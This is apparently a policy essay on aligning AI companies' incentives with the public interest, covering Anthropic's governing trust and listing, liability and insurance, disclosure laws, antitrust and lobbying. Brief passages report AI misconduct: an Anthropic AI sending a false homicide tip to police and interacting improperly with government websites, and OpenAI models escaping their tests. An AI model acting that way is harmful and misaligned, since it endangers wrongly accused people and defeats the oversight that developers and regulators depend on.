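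Evidently many investors weren't put off. They are used to founders who keep control, since 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4. But founders of the most promising companies can demand more control because investors are so eager to buy, so the figures don't show that limiting stockholders' power makes companies successful.

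The high share price is hard to interpret, because buyers may believe that a careful company will earn more or that the trust will never get in the way of profit. Critics of the trust would find the second belief discouraging.

The founders have far more money at stake than the trustees. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Even after giving away 80%, a founder would keep about $4 billion, and the value of the donation would also depend on the share price. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. They make up about 5% of the company and were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. They are Class N shares, which give the fund money to spend on the public but no vote on how Anthropic behaves. People who care about the fund's work will also have a reason to want the share price to rise, much like the OpenAI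 Foundation's directors.

Suppliers and lenders can pressure Anthropic without having any votes. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Because the targets are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a six-month delay would put that money at risk, but the trust's directors would have to consider that risk. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for equipment. The debt normally carries 9% interest, or about $3.8 billion a year if Anthropic used all of it.

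Anthropic is in a better position than most companies to withstand this pressure. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand even before the offering, so it could lose Google's $30 billion and keep going. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic could pay for a short delay out of its savings, but it needs fast-growing sales to meet those commitments. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote in the filing that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own AI research. Directors who wanted to slow that work would be opposing the company's main business plan.

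### A mission that is hard to check

The trust is supposed to hold Anthropic to the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Almost any decision could fit this purpose. For example, Anthropic could sincerely defend releasing a powerful model early to help doctors or holding it back to avoid helping hackers. The charter contains no test that a trustee who disagreed could use to prove the company wrong.

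Anthropic has tried to be more specific in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses the company's progress in five areas, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress on faith. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, which is more than Delaware requires. The trustees contribute a closing commentary.

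Some of the evidence is concrete, such as Anthropic's report that people defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws before attackers could exploit them. That is a large benefit if the count is right, but it doesn't show whether Claude also helped attackers or how much risk Anthropic took when it released the model. The company chose the five areas and graded its own work in them. Several depend mostly on other people, so progress in them may not reflect how well Anthropic behaved.

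Without amending the charter, the trustees could make it easier to check whether Anthropic is following its mission. They could publish how often the directors they appoint have voted against management, what the disagreements were about and who won, leaving out details that would help an attacker or a competitor. A year with no disagreements wouldn't prove that the trust was weak, since managers may drop a plan they expect it to oppose. But if the trust's directors had never voted against the founders in several years of rapid releases, the public would have good reason to doubt that they ever would.

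## Can law bring company incentives closer to the public interest?

OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general bind only OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders chose how tightly its trust would bind the company. A law can cover both companies and all their rivals. In the three-week example, the company skips the safety tests because it expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage from an accident. Lawmakers could order the tests, but they would need to know which ones matter, and AI companies usually know more about that than officials do. Lawmakers could instead make the company pay for more of the damage and let it work out how to avoid causing it.

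### Making companies pay for accidents

American victims of an AI accident often have to prove negligence, meaning the company took less care than a reasonable one would have. In theory, a court asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. In practice, courts mostly compare the company with the rest of its industry, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). If no AI company spends three weeks testing its models for hacking abilities, one that skips the tests may owe nothing to patients harmed when its model is used to hack a hospital.

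Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. It therefore gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even one that no rival uses. It also has a reason to limit how widely it sells a risky model, because even a careful company will cause roughly ten times as many accidents if it sells to ten times as many customers. Under negligence law, a careful company pays for none of those accidents.

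Strict liability can go too far if somebody else, such as a hospital that never updated its software, could have prevented the accident more cheaply. Trout would confine it to a narrow set of catastrophes that hurt people outside the transaction. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is wider in one way, because it treats software as a product. People injured by a defective program won't have to prove negligence, though they will still have to prove the defect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

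American juries have also begun to treat the design of digital products as a possible source of harm. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a teenager, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. These sums are negligible for both companies, but *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, argues that the verdict also affects directors. Delaware law requires directors to monitor the risks most important to the company's business, and those who make no effort to do so breach their duty of loyalty. After such a verdict, a board can hardly dismiss harm to young users as an ordinary business risk. The duty is limited, however, because directors who study a danger and then accept it have usually fulfilled it.

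None of this helps with a disaster that would bankrupt the company. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI causes a small accident that could easily have become a disaster too large for the company to pay for, courts add punitive damages for having risked that disaster. LawAI and Robin Hanson favour similar rules.

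The company worth $1 trillion that runs a 1% yearly risk of doing $10 trillion of harm could never pay $9 trillion of that. If 1,000 near misses happen for every such disaster, or about ten a year, the court would add $9 billion in punitive damages for each near miss. A precaution that halved both the near misses and the disasters would save the company $45 billion a year in punitive damages, on top of the $5 billion it would save without them. The total is the $50 billion that the precaution is worth to society, so the company would be willing to pay $20 billion for it.

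However, the court would have to guess how many near misses happen for every disaster. If the true number were 100, the right charge would be $90 billion. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damage, so an accident that did $10 million of harm would normally justify less than $100 million. A legislature might avoid this limit by making the charge a tax, but no charge works if the first serious accident is the disaster itself.

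### Compulsory insurance

An insured company has less reason to be careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions improve the company's conduct more than the coverage worsens it. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, manages moral hazard by employing nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and basing its prices partly on what they find.

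Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but he thinks a badly designed requirement would achieve almost nothing:

| | Likely to do little | Likely to improve safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | The few developers of the most capable models |
| What it covers | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes that insurers usually exclude |
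| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including the company's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and no subsidiaries |

If Google could buy the insurance from its own subsidiary, it would only be moving money within the company. Small accidents give an insurer little information that the AI company doesn't already have, and the insurer can set a price and wait for claims. But an insurer that could lose $2 billion at once has to study in advance how that might happen.

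Competition can also discourage insurers from making their clients safer, because an insurer that spends money on a client's safety may lose that client to a cheaper rival. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer owned by the AI companies, like one that nuclear operators set up. If the AI companies refused to create one, the government could force ordinary insurers to share the risk. He also thinks insurance works better with strict liability, because under negligence law an insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping the industry's safety standards low.

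AI companies' ordinary insurance policies probably still cover most small accidents, although insurers have begun to exclude AI from some of them. Ordinary policies almost always exclude war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout expects that few insurers would willingly sell much more than $500 million of cover for AI catastrophes. At a yearly price of 10% of the maximum payout, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about what Anthropic earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026.

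The main weakness of insurance is the limited amount of cover available. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. The richest AI companies could pay that much themselves, so insurance would add little to what their victims could collect. Its main benefit would be that an outsider with money at stake would examine the company before an accident. But an insurer that owes at most $2 billion loses no more from a $3 trillion disaster than from a $3 billion one, so, like a company that can't pay the full damages, it has no extra financial incentive to prevent the larger disaster.

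Insurers also struggle to price dangers that nobody has imagined. They have done reasonably well with nuclear accidents, but they were badly unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and business closures during covid. Trout replies, fairly, that governments didn't foresee those events either. So neither insurers nor regulators would be a reliable guide to a new kind of AI disaster.

### Making companies reveal what they know

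Courts and insurers can do little about a danger that only the company knows about. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with public information about models, outside testing, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a law with several of these features. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December.

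| Law | Main duties for developers of the most capable models | Largest fine | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents (usually within 15 days), protect whistleblowers | $1 million a violation | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar publication duties, and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
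| AI Act (European Union) | Test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure models against theft | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

An amendment to the EU's law has postponed separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that these duties will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The delay matters to applicants whom an AI rejects, but the rules for the most capable models stay in place. Felstead credits those rules with raising safety standards for every company at once.

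A $1 million fine in California wouldn't persuade OpenAI to spend three weeks on tests if the delay lost it $500 million of sales, because it earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The maximum European fine is 3% of annual revenue, or $1.5 billion on OpenAI's $50 billion. If breaking a European duty saved a company $500 million, a 1 in 3 chance of a $1.5 billion fine would be enough to cancel the gain.

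The American laws also let each company decide most of what it promises. A company that promises a particular test can be penalized for not running it, while a vague framework is easy to comply with. Companies that dislike risk therefore have a reason to promise less.

Whistleblowers could reveal some of what the documents leave out. But SB 53's special protection covers employees whose job involves dealing with the gravest risks, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not qualify. Even employees who keep their jobs may lose money if the disclosure lowers the price of their shares.

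Some dangers fall outside these laws. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, OpenAI's systems flagged a user in June 2025 for planning gun violence, and a safety team urged the company to tell the authorities. OpenAI's leaders decided the threat wasn't credible and imminent enough and closed the account instead. In February 2026 that user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and seven lawsuits followed. SB 53 wasn't in force when OpenAI made its decision, and its reporting rules cover catastrophes, not threats by a single user. Canada is considering requiring companies to report such threats. This might save lives, but companies would also have to tell the police about private conversations, many of them harmless.

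The American government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In the accord of September 2026, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a committee of directors read the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text allows for the steps to be made law. Even without a new law, the audits could matter in court, because directors who had read an auditor's warning could hardly claim they didn't know about the danger.

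The White House went further a few weeks later, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. According to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the administration responded that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional." It made this demand even though the president says he doesn't want new regulations.

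### Holding companies to their missions

The leading companies have all said publicly that they want to benefit humanity, and courts can sometimes enforce what a company says. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which often criticises the industry, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that despite their different legal forms they all resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest." That is too sweeping, given Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the delays that OpenAI's safety committee obtained. Lévesque argues more convincingly that legal form alone doesn't make a company keep its promises.

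According to a summary of Lévesque's report *Coming Soon* (2026), the companies' incentive to put the mission first is likely to shrink further as they go public, but shareholder activism and securities law could offer new ways to press them to do so. Activists can't outvote Anthropic's founders. Securities law is more promising because investors can sue a listed company over a false statement that led them to overpay for its shares.

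Courts enforce only statements that someone can test. General Motors' driverless car company, Cruise, said that its cars took the "human out of the loop," when remote operators were stepping in every four or five miles. A judge let investors sue over that phrase but dismissed their complaint about "fully autonomous." Courts have likewise treated Tesla's phrase "absurdly safe" as ordinary sales talk. They would probably treat a promise to benefit humanity the same way, but might allow a suit over a company's false claim that it had tested a model for hacking abilities.

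*AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, an opinion article from Basis Point Insight, argues that public benefit corporations should have to set specific, measurable goals with deadlines. That would give courts something to enforce. Companies might then pursue the targets at the expense of the mission, so the goals would work best if they required things that are hard to fake, such as letting an outside auditor test every model before its release.

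Even a well-written goal can go unenforced if only investors can sue over it. Suppose a listed company secretly skips a promised test, releases its model early and makes more money. The share price may not fall when the news comes out, and investors who lost nothing have no claim. The people the model endangered can't sue under securities law. Enforcement by a state attorney general, as at OpenAI, avoids this problem because the state doesn't have to show that anyone lost money on shares.

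### Letting rivals slow down together

Companies might also be safer if the law let them cooperate. Felstead lists several forms of cooperation, including testing each other's models, sharing accident reports and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Shared tests carry little legal risk, but a joint pause carries much more.

Antitrust law treats agreements to hold back products with suspicion because companies can profit from them at their customers' expense. Suppose three companies each plan to spend $5 billion on a new model, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other two. If they all agree to wait a year, each delays the spending and keeps its customers. Their profits rise whether or not the models would have been dangerous, and customers wait a year longer for a better product.

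Safety isn't a complete defence either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that an industry can't justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and AI companies would have to argue something close to that.

In September 2026, nine days after the leaders of four AI companies called for slower development, the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported on a suit accusing the companies of coordinating a slowdown at their subscribers' expense. Public statements that a slowdown would be good don't prove an agreement, but the suit may lead companies' lawyers to advise executives to say less to their rivals.

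AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. A Law360 headline gives the administration's reaction: *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For instance, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, and registering a joint research project under a 1984 law reduces the damages they risk.

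Those options suit shared research better than they suit a long pause. In 2024 Anthropic asked for guidance on what current law allows, a narrower request than an exemption. Guidance would have been useful, because that year the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. If Congress does grant an exemption, it could cover only named dangers, require an official to attend the meetings, forbid discussion of prices and set an end date. A law that imposed the pause directly would need no exemption, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring.

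### When companies help write the rules

All of these tools depend on lawmakers, whom AI companies try to influence. Two California bills allow a rough comparison. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and would have let the state sue those that didn't. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
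| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Opposed it in a letter to its sponsor, Scott Wiener, and preferred federal rules | Didn't endorse it, and asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European standards instead |
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it before it passed |
| Google | Opposed it | Didn't publicly endorse it, while a trade group it helps fund criticised it |
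| Meta | Opposed it, partly because of its effect on freely downloadable models | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it |

The companies and their leaders have also spent heavily on politics. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes most state regulation of AI. Meta set up its own political groups that year to support candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. For 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, Google well over $10 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each, though these sums cover every issue the companies lobbied on.

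Each company's position is consistent with both sincere belief and commercial advantage. Anthropic's founders have worried about AI catastrophes for years, and SB 53 mostly requires documents that Anthropic was already publishing, so the law burdens its rivals more. Meta may sincerely believe that open models spread power more widely, and it was also giving such models away. The AI Now Institute's *Related Press* quotes staff member Kate Brennan accusing OpenAI of promoting policies "for its own benefit." Nearly every company that lobbies probably does the same, but a policy can benefit both the company and the public.

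A company's changes of position are more informative if they follow its commercial needs. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. Two years later, when OpenAI had stronger competitors, he told senators that requiring approval before a release would be disastrous. By December 2026, after its models had escaped from their tests, OpenAI was asking for strict limits again. The first two positions look like those of a company seeking protection when it was ahead and freedom when rivals were catching up. But Altman could also have changed his mind about the danger, and the latest change followed real accidents.

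Better evidence would come from cases where a company's beliefs conflict with its commercial advantage. A company that believes its warnings should support some rules that hurt it more than they hurt its rivals, and it should ask for the same things in private letters to lawmakers as it does in public. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and permission to agree on limits with each other. The two requests are consistent, because either would stop rivals from racing ahead. But Ferguson could test the companies by offering a narrow antitrust exemption that requires a government observer at their discussions, which a company that mainly wanted safety would have little reason to refuse.

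Companies can also shape rules without lobbying. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that they write the law's "first draft," because lawmakers copy practices that companies have already adopted. This makes the rules practical, but the law may leave out whatever the companies overlooked. Their safety frameworks and SB 53 both deal mainly with weapons, hacking and loss of control, and barely mention flattery or manipulative advertising.

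### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Suppose audits and paperwork cost every AI company $20 million a year. OpenAI would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million of revenue would spend 20%. Small companies seem to feel this burden strongly. The Associated Press article *AI founders cheer as Trump calls for industry to self-police* (2026) describes start-up founders and investors in San Francisco celebrating the president's opposition to regulation.

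Lawmakers can exempt small companies. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used a very large amount of computing power to train their models. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend updating them as the technology changes. If better algorithms let a small company build a dangerous model cheaply, the company would fall below an old threshold.

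How much a rule entrenches large companies also depends on what it requires. A licence that takes years to get keeps newcomers out, and a private agreement among today's leaders could do the same. Liability grows with the harm a company causes, so a start-up with few users and a safe product would pay little. A compulsory pause like the one Amodei proposed would even give smaller rivals time to catch up. That would help competition but shrink the lead that lets a careful company take its time.
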